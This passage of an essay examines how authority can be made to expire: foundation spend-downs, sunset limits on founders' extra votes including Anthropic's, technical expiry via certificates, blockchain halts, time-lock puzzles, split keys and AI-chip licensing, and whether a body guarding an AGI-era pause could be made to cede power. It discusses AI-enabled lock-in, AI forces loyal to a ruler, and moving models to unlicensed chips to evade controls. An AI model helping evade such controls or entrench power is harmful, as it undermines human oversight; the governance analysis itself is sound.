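Atlantic spent the four years in between winding down and paying out grants it had already promised. Its staff had peaked at 124 in 2010, and it closed its regional offices as their work ended. Two of the harder problems, according to Lurie (2020) in *Operating for Limited Life*, were keeping the people needed for the final tasks and selling investments in time to pay for the grants. A perpetual foundation can wait for a fallen market to recover, but one with two years left may have to sell while prices are low.

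Some of the work continued after both closures. Atlantic's last and largest grants set up a fellowship program that outlived it. Rosenwald's trustees transferred some cash to another family foundation to continue work on race relations, according to records of the Julius Rosenwald Fund (1948). A donor who wants the family's control to end should bar gifts to any foundation that the same family or trustees run. Otherwise, the family or trustees could meet the deadline by moving the money to another foundation they control.

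Hardly any data exist on how many foundations that plan to close do so on time. The Foundation Center, a research group, surveyed about 1,000 American family foundations for a 2009 report. About 12 percent planned a limited life, 63 percent expected to last forever, and the rest had not decided. Fortune wrote in 2025 that limited lives were becoming more popular. But the Foundation Center's survey covered only intentions, and the famous cases are a biased sample because a foundation that quietly drops its end date attracts little attention.

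### Why spending does the binding

The credibility of a foundation's end date depends on its spending, because trustees can change a date in a charter but cannot easily get back money they have given away. Federal programs have the reverse problem, since their funding can continue after their legal authority expires.

Suppose a foundation has $100 million and earns 5 percent a year above inflation. If it spends $5 million a year, it spends only its earnings and can last forever. If it spends $8 million a year, it ends the first year with $97 million. The next year it earns $4.85 million, so the fund falls by $3.15 million, and it keeps shrinking faster each year. A fund of size *F* with a return of *r* and yearly spending of *s* lasts ln(*s*/(*s* − *rF*))/ln(1 + *r*) years if *s* is larger than *rF*. This foundation would therefore run out of money in about 20 years.

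| Yearly spending from $100 million | 3% return | 5% return | 7% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 31 years | Forever | Forever |
| $6 million | 23 years | 37 years | Forever |
| $8 million | 16 years | 20 years | 31 years |
| $10 million | 12 years | 14 years | 18 years |

American tax law requires most private foundations to pay out about 5 percent of their investment assets a year, so a foundation with good returns can obey the law and never close. The table also shows that spending a fixed amount each year is an unreliable way to close on a set date, because two extra percentage points of return extend the fund's life from 20 years to 31. Spending a rising share of the remaining assets is safer. With 20 years to go, the foundation spends one twentieth of its assets, then one nineteenth the next year, and everything in the last year, so the fund runs out on time regardless of market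 returns.

The Gates Foundation is the largest test of such a plan. Bill Gates recalled in a 2025 essay that its first charter, in 2000, had it closing "several decades after our deaths". The charter later set the closure at 20 years after his death. In May 2025 he announced that the foundation would close on December 31, 2045, which meant changing the charter again (Channels TV's *Gates Foundation To Spend $200bn Through 2045 When It Will Shut Down*).

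Each change shortened the foundation's expected life. Under the previous plan, it could have closed in 2045 only if Gates had died in 2025. If he lives to 90, the new closing date is about 20 years earlier than the old one. But the board can presumably also postpone the date, and after Gates dies it may have no member who feels as strongly about closing.

The Gates Foundation's announced spending would not exhaust its money by the end of 2045 if investments did well. The foundation had an endowment of $77 billion, Gates pledged about $107 billion more, to be paid over time, and the plan was to spend $200 billion over 20 years, or $10 billion a year, according to PBS's *Bill Gates pledges remaining fortune to Gates Foundation* (2025). If the combined $184 billion earned 5 percent a year above inflation, about $157 billion in today's money would be left at the deadline. To finish on time, the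 foundation would have to spend nearly $15 billion a year. Spending $10 billion a year would be enough only if returns averaged no more than about 0.8 percent above inflation. The plan could still succeed, because the $200 billion is a rough figure that the foundation can raise. Its yearly spending will help show whether it is on course to meet the date.

### Founders' extra votes

A founder's votes, unlike a foundation's money, do not run out with use. Many companies have a dual-class structure, in which each founder's share typically carries ten votes and each share sold to the public carries one. At that ratio, a founder who owns just over 9 percent of all the shares has a majority of the votes. In 2025, 41 percent of companies going public in the United States had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years, according to figures from the finance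 professor Jay Ritter (cited in Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

Investors who oppose permanent founder control accept that founder control can help at first. *Letter to Delaware State Bar Association* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) argues that dual-class companies tend to lose value over time, as the founder's insights become outdated and the gap between ownership and control widens. Ritter found that dual-class technology companies beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. The two claims are compatible, since three years is too short to reveal a problem that appears in the tenth year. Ritter's result may also arise because founders of promising companies can insist on keeping control.

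A company can end the extra votes through limits based on time, dilution or events, according to Mondaq's *Teck's Dual Class Amendment*.

| Limit | When the extra votes end | How the holder can put it off |
|---|---|---|
| Time | On a set date | Win a vote to move the date |
| Dilution | When the holder's stake or voting power falls below a set level | Keep the high-vote shares and sell others |
| Event | Usually when the founder dies or becomes unable to serve | Stay on, if the event is a departure |

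Time limits are the easiest to check, but when a company first sells shares it has to guess how long the founder will be useful. A founder close to the date may also rush to sell the company or make other decisions that favor whoever currently controls it. Tying expiry to an event such as the founder's departure better fits the reason for the extra votes, since investors wanted that particular person in charge. But a founder who is no longer useful can then control the company for decades by not leaving.

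Companies rarely set an expiry date for high-vote shares. Jenkins (2025) reports a count of 24 American companies with time limits and 120 with dilution limits. The breakdown of the time limits adds up to 34, so the count of 24 may be too low, but only six of them take effect within the seven years that a leading investors' group recommends. In 2023, holders of high-vote shares in the Canadian mining company Teck accepted a six-year limit in exchange for two thirds of an ordinary share for each high-vote share they held.

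### Whether companies keep to the date

The evidence on extensions comes from individual cases and is mixed. *Extending Dual Class Stock* (Berger, Fisch and Solomon, 2023) names Yelp and Evo Payments among the companies whose limits took effect. Lyft's founders gave up their extra votes in 2025, before the company's dilution limit required it.

Google's founders kept control without changing any expiry date by having the company, now Alphabet, issue non-voting shares. It could use these to pay employees and buy other businesses without diluting the founders' votes. Facebook proposed similar shares but dropped the plan in 2017 to settle a lawsuit.

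The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, has twice tried to extend its founder's control. In 2020 it replaced a dilution limit on that control with an expiry date, December 22, 2025. A Delaware court upheld the change in 2022 because an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders had approved it. The company then moved its legal home from Delaware to Nevada. In 2025 it asked shareholders to move the date to December 2035, and this time the founder, Jeff Green, could vote without restriction. *Double Trouble* (Grogan-Fenn, 2025) puts his share of the votes at 48.4 percent, so if everyone voted, he needed only about 3 percent of the remaining votes for a majority.

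The proposal was also bundled with an unrelated change on jury trials, so shareholders could not vote on the two separately. The payments company Wise had just won a ten-year extension by combining it with a move of its main stock listing to the United States, over the objections of one of its founders. Minerva Analytics' *Minerva DCSS Briefing Selected Highlights* (2025) warns that more companies may copy the tactic. Thomas Bolger, an analyst at the firm, told Grogan-Fenn that the limit is "a sunset provision in name only" if founders can vote on their own extension.

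Bolger suggests a second ballot for independent shareholders alone. Berger and colleagues object that large investors oppose extensions as a matter of policy and would refuse even a good one. They propose that each company state in its charter, before going public, who may approve an extension and on what grounds. Founders would then have less reason to demand a very long first term as insurance. Berger's law firm represented Green in the first extension, but the proposal is sound as long as the charter does not let the founder's own votes decide. Buyers could at least see the terms and pay less for the shares if they disliked them.

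### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, chose an event. Its shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after it raised $81.3 billion (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, describes a single Class F share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters that go to shareholders. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds that share. Another single share, Class T, belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of Anthropic's board.

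The founders' share has no economic value, and new stock cannot dilute its votes. Dilution, the limit that companies use most, therefore cannot end the founders' control. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would usually take away much of their control under an ordinary dual-class structure but takes away none here.

Lichtenberg reports that the Class F share disappears once the number of founders in the holding company has been below three for 90 days. Only the original seven count, so they cannot extend their control by recruiting successors. The 90-day period presumably guards against an accidental lapse. But five founders have to leave before the limit applies, and the share has no fixed end date. If founders now around 40 all stayed in the holding company until they died, they would probably keep control into the 2070s. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*,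 Mowshowitz (2026) expects the founders to largely run the company indefinitely and notes that they and the employees can together overrule the trust.

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic justifies this arrangement by saying the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". If that is right, their control should last as long as they stay. But the limit offers no protection if they stay and become worse stewards. In *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asks who could refuse when commercial pressure conflicts with the company's stated purpose. He recalls that OpenAI's board fired its chief executive in 2023 and had to take him back within days.

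The usual remedy, a date on which every share gets one vote, would give more power to investors, whose influence Anthropic designed the structure to limit. When the founders' share ends, the trust will still choose most of the directors, and the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover harder. The trust would then be the strongest power in the company, and its share has no expiry date. Anthropic could limit the founders without giving investors more power by adding a fixed date to the existing trigger. Only trustees whom the founders cannot remove would be able to extend that date.

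## Making authority expire by technical means

A founder's extra votes end on time only if directors, shareholders and sometimes judges treat them as ended. Software can check the date and stop working once that date passes, so the holder cannot keep a power simply by ignoring the rule. But whoever writes the software, issues the keys or owns the machines may be able to undo the limit.

| Method | What happens at the end | Who could override it |
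|---|---|---|
| Expiring certificate | Other computers stop accepting the holder's credential | The issuer, or whoever makes the software that checks it |
| Halt built into a program | The program shuts down | Its developers, or any user who can edit the code |
| Time-lock puzzle | A secret becomes readable | Its maker, or anyone who finds a shortcut |
| Split key | The holder's credential lapses unless enough people sign a new one | Enough of those people acting together |
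| Chip licence | The chip stops computing | The licensing authority, the manufacturer, or an owner who can tamper with the chip |

### How web certificates expire

A secure website has a certificate, a small file that links its domain name to an encryption key. A company called a certificate authority signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the domain. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008) sets out the internet standard for certificates, which gives each one a start date and an end date. The visitor's browser compares these dates with its own clock and shows a warning if the certificate has expired. The site's owner cannot change the end date, because the signature would no longer match the file. For devices that need a permanent certificate, the standard sets the end date to the last second of the year 9999.

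Web certificates once lasted up to five years. The maximum was 398 days until March 2026, when it fell to 200. It will drop to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029, according to *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025). The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate issuers and browser makers, approved this schedule in April 2025. The forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records that 25 issuers voted in favor, five abstained and none objected. Apple proposed the change and voted for it, as did Google, Microsoft and Mozilla.

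The issuers had less choice than the vote suggests. Browser makers can set the term because a certificate is useless if the main browsers reject it. When the issuers refused a shorter term in 2020, Apple imposed the 398-day limit on its own, as Ristić recalls in *Certificate lifetimes to shrink to just forty-seven days*.

An issuer can also revoke a certificate, cancelling it before it expires. This works only if someone notices a problem, the issuer acts on it and the visitor's browser finds out in time. Industry rules require revocation within 24 hours in some cases, but the CA/Browser Forum notes that issuers do not always comply and that browsers' checks can be slow or fail. Expiry requires only that the browser check the date. *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026) cites the unreliability of revocation as one reason Let's Encrypt, a large issuer,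 now offers certificates that last just 160 hours.

If a thief copies a site's key at a random moment in its certificate's term and nobody revokes the certificate, the thief can use the key for half the term on average.

| Term of the certificate | Average time the stolen key works | Renewals a year |
|---|---|---|
| 398 days | 199 days | About 1 |
| 200 days | 100 days | About 2 |
| 100 days | 50 days | About 4 |
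| 47 days | 23.5 days | About 8 |
| 160 hours | 80 hours | About 55 |

The shorter term helps only if the owner switches to a new key at each renewal. It also makes manual renewal impractical. Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming* reports that TWCA, a Taiwanese issuer that abstained, thought the step from 100 days to 47 too drastic and warned that sites unable to automate might give up encryption. Let's Encrypt chose a 90-day term in 2015 partly because people could still manage it by hand. According to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, it now considers automation common enough to cut the term to 45 days by February 2028.

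The same design could limit an official power. If an agency's access depends on a credential that someone else must renew every few weeks, that person can end the access by doing nothing. The credential's term also limits how long the power can outlast the law. If the court's approvals under Section 702 had lasted 47 days, the surveillance would have ended by late July 2026 instead of March 2027.

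But automated renewal involves little review. An issuer's software confirms that the applicant controls the domain, and can do so hundreds of times without anyone asking whether the site should have a certificate. A drafter who wants quick expiry and real scrutiny could let software renew the credential every week, but only within a six-month or one-year period that a legislature has approved.

Issuers can also lie about dates. Industry rules told them to stop signing certificates with SHA-1, an aging algorithm, by January 1, 2016, and browsers enforced this by checking each certificate's start date, which the issuer fills in. WoSign, a Chinese issuer, backdated certificates it signed after the deadline. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, announced in *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) that it would reject new certificates from WoSign and from StartCom, which WoSign had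 bought without disclosing it, and would immediately drop their older ones too if it found more backdating. The technical check had failed, and the deadline held because a browser maker could shut the issuer out of the market.

### Software that stops at a set block

Zcash is a digital currency that lets people hide the details of their payments. Computers called nodes keep its shared ledger and add a batch of transactions, called a block, about every 75 seconds, so the block number works as a clock.

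Zcash's *Release Support* explains that each version of zcashd, the original Zcash node program, generally worked for 16 weeks, then shut down at a set block and would not restart. Version 5.9.0, released on April 19, 2024, was set to shut down at block 2,606,000, which the developers expected on August 9. A new version usually came out every six weeks, so operators who updated regularly never reached the limit.

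The developers lacked the resources to maintain old versions forever, and the known shutdown dates helped them schedule changes to the network's rules. They also treated each update as the operator's renewed agreement to those rules, and an operator who did not update dropped out.

The limit was easy to avoid. An early version had a setting that turned it off, and Electric Coin Company's *Release Cycle Update* promised that the developers would always allow this. Later documentation instead told users who wanted a different policy to get the program from another source. The code is public, so any competent programmer could remove the limit.

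The final version of zcashd stopped on July 18, 2026, at block 3,417,100. Zcash reports that every "unmodified" copy shut down. A developer wrote in *Zcash Z3 updates (formerly Zcashd Deprecation)* that the retirement had been delayed because a rise in the currency's price brought in more users. New versions kept zcashd running in the meantime. The network continued on replacement programs, and code from the Zcash Foundation shows that at least one of them has the same kind of built-in halt.

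### Ethereum's six postponements

Ethereum, a much larger blockchain, had a harsher deadline. It originally relied on miners, whose computers compete to solve puzzles for the right to add the next block. The developers planned to replace miners with people who put down deposits to do the same job, which would cost miners their income. In August 2015, the developers added a "difficulty bomb", a rule that would make the puzzles exponentially harder until nobody could add a block. Tual (2015), in *Ethereum Protocol Update 1*, wrote that the bomb guaranteed a changeover within 16 months, by about December 2016. Ethereum did not drop mining until September 15, 2022.

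The developers had postponed the bomb six times by then. Anyone can propose a postponement, as Conner (2019) did in *EIP-2384* and Beiko, Hancock and Rush (2021) did in *EIP-4345*. The teams that write Ethereum's main programs then have to include the change, and the people who run nodes have to install the new version. Haynes, Klopfenstein and Nag, who helped write the last proposal, describe the delay as a decision by the community and the core developers to allow time for finishing touches.

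| Upgrade that delayed the bomb | Took effect | Who proposed the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Byzantium | October 2017 | Schoedon and Buterin |
| Constantinople | February 2019 | Schoedon |
| Muir Glacier | January 2020 | Conner |
| London | August 2021 | Hancock |
| Arrow Glacier | December 2021 | Beiko and colleagues |
| Gray Glacier | June 2022 | Haynes and colleagues |

In principle, this was a demanding renewal rule. *Gray Glacier Upgrade Announcement* (Beiko, 2022) warned that nodes without the new version would be stuck on an incompatible chain, so each delay required most operators to update their software. They did so every time because hardly any of them wanted the network to freeze. The replacement was not ready, so the developers could not credibly threaten to let the bomb go off. A critic in the online discussion of *EIP-5133*, the proposal behind Gray Glacier, complained that the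 upgrade was five years overdue.

The deadline may still have helped, because it forced the developers to choose a new date in public each time they postponed it. The last delay was only about 100 days, and they made the change before it ran out.

The bomb did not stop miners who wanted to carry on. Locke (2022) reports in *Ethereum miners behind proposed fork say they’ve dismantled the ‘difficulty bomb’* that, before the change, one group announced it had removed the bomb from its own copy of Ethereum. The copy went ahead but attracted little business. CF Benchmarks, which publishes price indexes, explains in *Why there won’t be a regulated ETH Proof of Work Benchmark* why it judged the copy not "material". Mining lost its importance to Ethereum because users and exchanges followed the developers to the new system.

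### Time-lock puzzles

A time-lock puzzle keeps information secret until someone finishes a long calculation. A drafter could use one to guarantee that a successor gets an old body's records. It could also release a signed order that cancels the holder's credentials, and the holder could not block it.

Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, describe a design based on repeated squaring. Alice wants to seal a message for a certain time:

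1. She picks two large secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and multiplies them to get *n*.
2. She multiplies the number of seconds the lock should last by the number of squarings the solver's computer can do in a second. This gives *t*.
3. She picks a starting number *a*. The lock depends on the number *b* that results from squaring *a* a total of *t* times, keeping only the remainder after division by *n* each time.
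4. She encrypts the message with an ordinary key *K*. She publishes the encrypted message along with *n*, *a*, *t* and the sum *K* + *b*, also reduced to its remainder.
5. She deletes *p*, *q* and everything else.

The solver has to find *b* = *a*^(2ᵗ) mod *n*, then subtract it from the published sum to get *K*. Each squaring starts from the result of the previous one, so a thousand computers are no faster than one. Alice knows *p* and *q*, so she can shorten the work by calculating φ = (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) and replacing the huge exponent 2ᵗ with its remainder after division by φ.

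In a toy example, *p* = 11 and *q* = 23, so *n* = 253 and φ = 220, with *a* = 2 and *t* = 8. The solver's eight squarings give 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36 and 31, so *b* = 31. (The third result is 3 because 16² = 256 = 253 + 3.) Alice divides 2⁸ = 256 by 220, which leaves 36, and calculates 2³⁶ mod 253, which is also 31. If her key is 100, she publishes 131. The shortcut saves little here, but for a puzzle with trillions of squarings it takes only a few thousand multiplications.

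Alice can therefore open the puzzle at any time if she secretly keeps *p* and *q*, and nobody can check that she deleted them. The delay also doesn't start until someone begins the calculation. Rivest and colleagues point out that a ten-year puzzle needs a computer working on it for ten years, and they thought the method best for delays of less than a month.

Rivest tried a much longer delay in April 1999, with a puzzle of about 80 trillion squarings meant to take 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer, solved it on April 15, 2019, after running an ordinary desktop processor for more than three years, according to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*. A second team started later and finished on May 10 after two months, using a programmable chip, as Rivest (2019) notes in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*.

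Neither solver found a mathematical shortcut, so both did all the squarings, but Rivest said hardware and software had improved more than he predicted. The second team was about 20 times as fast as Fabrot, so even in a single year, how long the lock lasted depended heavily on who was trying to open it. Rivest has since set a new puzzle, which should last at least 15 years, according to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations*.

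A mathematical shortcut would do more damage than faster hardware, because anyone who can factor *n* into *p* and *q* can use Alice's method to open the puzzle almost at once. RSA, a widely used encryption system, depends on the same problem. In February 2020 researchers factored RSA-250, a test number 829 bits long, and cryptographers now consider 1,024-bit RSA keys too weak. Rivest's 1999 puzzle used a number 2,048 bits long, but anyone who seals a secret for 35 years has to guess how much mathematics will advance.

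Other kinds of encryption carry similar risks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that its Mythos model found a hidden symmetry in HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack is still slow, but HAWK's keys would have to be twice as large to restore the intended security. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) adds that the company's findings did not compromise any system in use.

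Users of a weakened signature scheme can switch to a stronger one. Another advantage of short-lived certificates is that they speed up this switch, since old algorithms disappear within weeks once issuers stop using them. But nobody can repair a time-lock puzzle after publishing it, because anyone may have kept a copy.

### Splitting the key

A drafter can divide a secret key among several people instead of relying on a long calculation. In Adi Shamir's 1979 scheme, any group of at least a chosen size, called the threshold, can rebuild the key, and a smaller group learns nothing about it.

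With a threshold of two, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Suppose the secret is 7 and the line is *y* = 7 + 3*x*. One person gets the point (1, 10), another (2, 13) and a third (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and find the secret. One person alone can't narrow it down, because a line can run from a single point to any value on the axis. A threshold of three uses a curve that takes three points to fix, and so on. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders, as in the time-lock puzzle.

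Rivest and colleagues used this idea for timed release. Each of several agents publishes a new secret every hour. A user splits a key into shares and asks each agent to encrypt one share with the secret it will publish at a chosen future hour. The agents don't have to store anything for the user. The key stays hidden until that hour if fewer agents than the threshold are corrupt, and it becomes available then if at least the threshold number are still operating.

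Using the split key to sign the holder's credentials can make a power expire. If five people hold shares and three must take part, the power lapses as soon as three of them refuse. The table shows the trade-off in choosing a threshold, assuming that each of the five has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt and a separate 10 percent chance of being out of reach on the renewal date.

| Shares needed to renew | Chance that corrupt members can renew by themselves | Chance that too few can be reached |
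|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

These figures are too optimistic if the five have the same employer or government, because one threat or bribe could reach all of them. The holders can also pool their shares in private without leaving a trace. The shares should therefore go to people with opposing interests, including some who would gain if the power ended.

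The group should also never put the whole key together, because anyone who copied it could renew alone. With threshold signing, each person produces part of a signature and the key stays divided. The software that accepts the signature should reject any credential with too long a term. Otherwise a friendly group could sign ten years of renewals on its last day.

### Chips that need a fresh licence

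Some researchers want to apply the same approach to the specialized chips that train and run AI models. In 2024 James Petrie described offline licensing, a design in which a chip stops working unless it has an up-to-date licence from a regulator. The chip checks the regulator's digital signature on each licence, so it does not need an internet connection.

Petrie's version would be installed as an update to the chip's firmware, its built-in control software. It requires chips that reject unapproved firmware, block a return to older versions and have secure memory. Public documents suggested that Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time, already had these features. Petrie thought manufacturers could add licensing to such chips within a year.

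The stated weakness is that an owner with the right equipment could tamper with the hardware to get around the check. Petrie argued that this might be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on the thousands of chips a developer needs to train a leading model. Protections built into the hardware itself would be more secure but take longer to deploy.

Licensing would also miss chips that never received the update and chips from manufacturers outside the scheme. The manufacturer could sign new firmware that removes the check, so it would hold as much power as the regulator. A regulator that can shut down dangerous work can also shut down the work of a competitor or critic. Splitting the signing key among governments would reduce that risk, since none could grant or withhold a licence alone, but a deadlock would also stop useful computing.

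### What remains after the date

Technical expiry can cut off access, stop new signatures from working and halt computation on machines that check for permission. It is strongest when the check runs on a machine that the holder of the authority doesn't control. A website's owner cannot make a visitor's browser accept an expired certificate, but the owner of a Zcash node could edit the program on their own computer to keep it running past its expiry date. A drafter should give the check to those who would have to honor the authority, such as the companies that receive surveillance orders or the banks that make a body's payments.

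Copies are harder to deal with. A database can reject an official whose credential has expired, but the official may already have downloaded the files. Someone could also move an AI model trained on licensed chips to chips that need no licence. Deleting the originals does not solve either problem, and no lock can make people forget a message they have read or a method they have learned.

Technical limits also have little effect on loyalty or physical force. Soldiers cleared Parliament for Cromwell in 1653, and an army today might keep obeying a commander whose official access had expired. Armed supporters could seize the computers or threaten the people who hold the key shares. Removing such a commander takes people with force of their own who are willing to act, or perhaps AI systems built to carry out a shutdown on a set date.

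## Judging whether a body guarding a deliberative pause could give up power

Some philosophers think humanity should deliberate, perhaps for centuries, before taking steps it can't reverse. An institution would probably have to stop governments and companies from taking those steps in the meantime, and it might become too strong for anyone to remove. Its promise to step down could be believable for a short first term, while governments still had the means to enforce it. Each renewal would give the institution more time to become too strong for them to do so.

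### The long reflection and Hanson's objection

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a three-phase plan for humanity, which *What is existential security* quotes. Humanity would first reach existential security, where the risk of a catastrophe that destroys its future is low and stays low. It would then spend a long period, which Ord calls the long reflection, working out what is worth doing. It would only then try to achieve its potential, for instance by settling other star systems. The economist Robin Hanson notes in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021) that proposed lengths for the reflection run from centuries to millions of years.

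The plan seems to need an enforcer because a single defector could end the reflection for everyone. For example, the philosopher William MacAskill estimates in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way at close to the speed of light. If settled systems are easy to defend, whoever launched first could keep them indefinitely. A country could also build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, while others were still debating whether anyone should.

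Hanson thinks an enforcer of this kind might never end the pause. He argues that most irreversible change comes from many small choices that add up over a few decades, so preventing it for centuries would take much closer control than preventing nuclear war and would amount to world government. People who lived in a static society long enough could come to prefer it. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to end it.

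In a comment on Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord says Hanson is attacking a straw man. He says that he and MacAskill want to delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading humanity across the galaxy, and that neither of them proposed banning all new technology until the reflection is over. Ord also doubts that the deliberation needs a formal structure, since three thousand years of moral progress had none.

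This reply deals with Hanson's point about small choices, because most of society could keep changing, but it does less to address the problem of the enforcer. Although the debate can be informal, even a ban on two or three technologies needs formal enforcement, with inspectors in every country that could develop them and enough force to stop a government that refuses to comply.

Hanson's veto problem depends on the default rule. He assumes that the pause continues until a consensus ends it, which lets a small group block its end. Under a sunset clause, the pause would end unless enough members voted to continue it, so a small group could block renewal instead. That makes permanent rule less likely but increases the risk that the pause ends too soon.

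### A draft treaty with an end date

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has suggested time limits for a related body, an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Its paper *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what could happen if AGI led quickly to superintelligence. The project might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army and disarm every other power. It would then be a world government in practice, and others would regain power only if it chose to give power up.

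The note therefore favors an explicitly interim arrangement, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a certain number of years. Designing a good world government is very hard, and people should do it better after more thought and with AI help. Forethought holds these views only weakly. In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill similarly recommends that any major new institution of this kind need reauthorization after a set period.

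A companion note, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), includes a draft treaty with nine founding countries, led by the United States. Permanent arrangements would be due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner. Using both triggers is sensible because governments could argue for years about whether AI had met the definition of AGI. The draft leaves that question to an expert committee if necessary.

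The draft has no default rule for failed talks. If the members had no new agreement by 2045, the interim rules would presumably continue, as Intelsat's did, and those rules favor the United States. The renegotiation would also come after the project had built AGI, when the other members might have little left to bargain with.

Members could also move the end date, because two thirds of the votes can amend the draft treaty and votes depend on ownership. The United States would own 52 percent of the project and the other eight founders 15 percent in total, so the nine together would have just over two thirds. Companies could buy up to 23 percent but would get no votes. If they bought all 23 percent and the count excluded their shares, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 percent, and could postpone the end date on its own.

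Forethought's summary of the proposal includes a second safeguard, missing from the draft treaty, that requires two thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions. If the treaty included that rule, any four of the nine founders could block an extension.

### One month at a time

MacAskill suggests a much smaller first step in Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*. "Viatopia" means a society on track to reach a near-best outcome, whatever that turns out to be. As AI progress accelerates, the leading country could pause its most advanced AI development for one month, probably on its own and without losing its lead. If its leaders still needed time when the month ended, they could add another, and later perhaps several more.

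He applies the same idea to government. Once AI reaches human level and does what its developers intend, the leading country could invite all others to a one-month convention. The delegates would write a constitution on matters such as the rights of AI systems and the ownership of resources in space. If a month was too short, they could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate. Deliberation might take months or thousands of years, and people with better information than ours would decide how long.

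The same essay describes how a short hold on power could grow into a permanent one. Suppose the leaders of a world government are secure in power for 10 years. They use that time to make themselves secure for another 20, then use those 20 years to secure 40 more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The leaders don't have to plan for permanent rule at the start, and they may pass the point of no return well before the technology for permanent rule exists.

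Doubling the length of each term follows the same arithmetic whether it helps or harms. If the first term is ten years and each term is twice as long as the one before, *n* terms last 10(2ⁿ − 1) years in total, so ten terms last 10,230 years. A pause that started at one month and doubled each time would take 17 terms to pass 10,000 years, and the last term would run for about 5,500 years. MacAskill does not propose doubling, but nothing in his plan prevents it. A drafter can rule it out by making no term longer than the first.

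Short terms of equal length have a different drawback, which is that the pause can end too early even if each renewal is very likely. A one-month pause with a 99 percent chance of renewal every month will last 100 months on average, or a little over eight years. A 10,000-year reflection divided into century-long terms would need 99 renewals, each with a 99.3 percent chance of passing, to have an even chance of lasting that long.

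A pause as long as some philosophers want is hard to combine with a credible end date. Even if members were free to refuse any renewal, people who had seen 50 renewals in a row would find it hard to tell whether members had freely agreed or the vote was a formality.

MacAskill hopes that a little reflection will make leaders wise enough to want more of it. The escape-velocity warning suggests also checking, at each renewal, whether other people could still remove the guard as easily as they could a term earlier. Relevant evidence includes how many advanced chips and soldiers remain outside the guard's control, and who appoints the people who vote on renewal.

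### Would leaving suit the guard?

A holder of power may give it up because it gains by doing so, or at least loses little. The United States gave up its majority in Intelsat partly because a global network needed foreign partners. Advanced AI would weaken this motive, because the body guarding a pause could use AI workers and AI soldiers to run an economy and an army without foreign partners, or even its own citizens.

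Longer lives could make rulers less willing to give up power. MacAskill expects AI to speed up medicine so much that rulers might live indefinitely, which would give them far more years of power to lose. But *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would have held power only four years longer without aging, presumably because rivals and rebels removed many of them first. AI could help a ruler against both.

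Even a well-meaning guard would have reason to stay in power, since it could better protect what it values and may fear that its successors will be worse. Great wealth might make retirement more attractive, because former rulers could live in comfort and safety. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that wealth would also make permanent control easier to afford.

Governments may find it easiest to promise to share power before they know which of them will have it. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* compares such a promise to insurance, which people have to buy before lightning strikes the house. If the United States and China each had an even chance of dominating the world after AGI, both might prefer a guaranteed half to a gamble on everything or nothing.

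Once one government has won, though, it must give up half of what it holds to keep the promise. The insurance argument explains why a government would sign, but gives the winner no reason to comply. A reader of the essay similarly objected that stronger parties have often broken such deals. Forethought accepts that agreements between major powers would probably need AI to monitor and enforce them.

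### Could outsiders make it leave?

Outsiders with enough force can remove a body that wants to keep power, as Cromwell's soldiers did when no lawful means could dissolve the Long Parliament. Finnveden and colleagues list foreign intervention and internal rebellion among the main reasons that governments have fallen. Many coups succeed because soldiers or police take part or decline to stop them. AI forces reliably loyal to the guard would do neither, and a guard with no foreign rival would face no invasion.

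The guard could also afford to watch everyone. Finnveden and colleagues note that renting chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022, and they expect the price to fall a long way. They conclude that a dominant institution could assign one AI system to each person for a small fraction of economic output, although they doubt it would need to.

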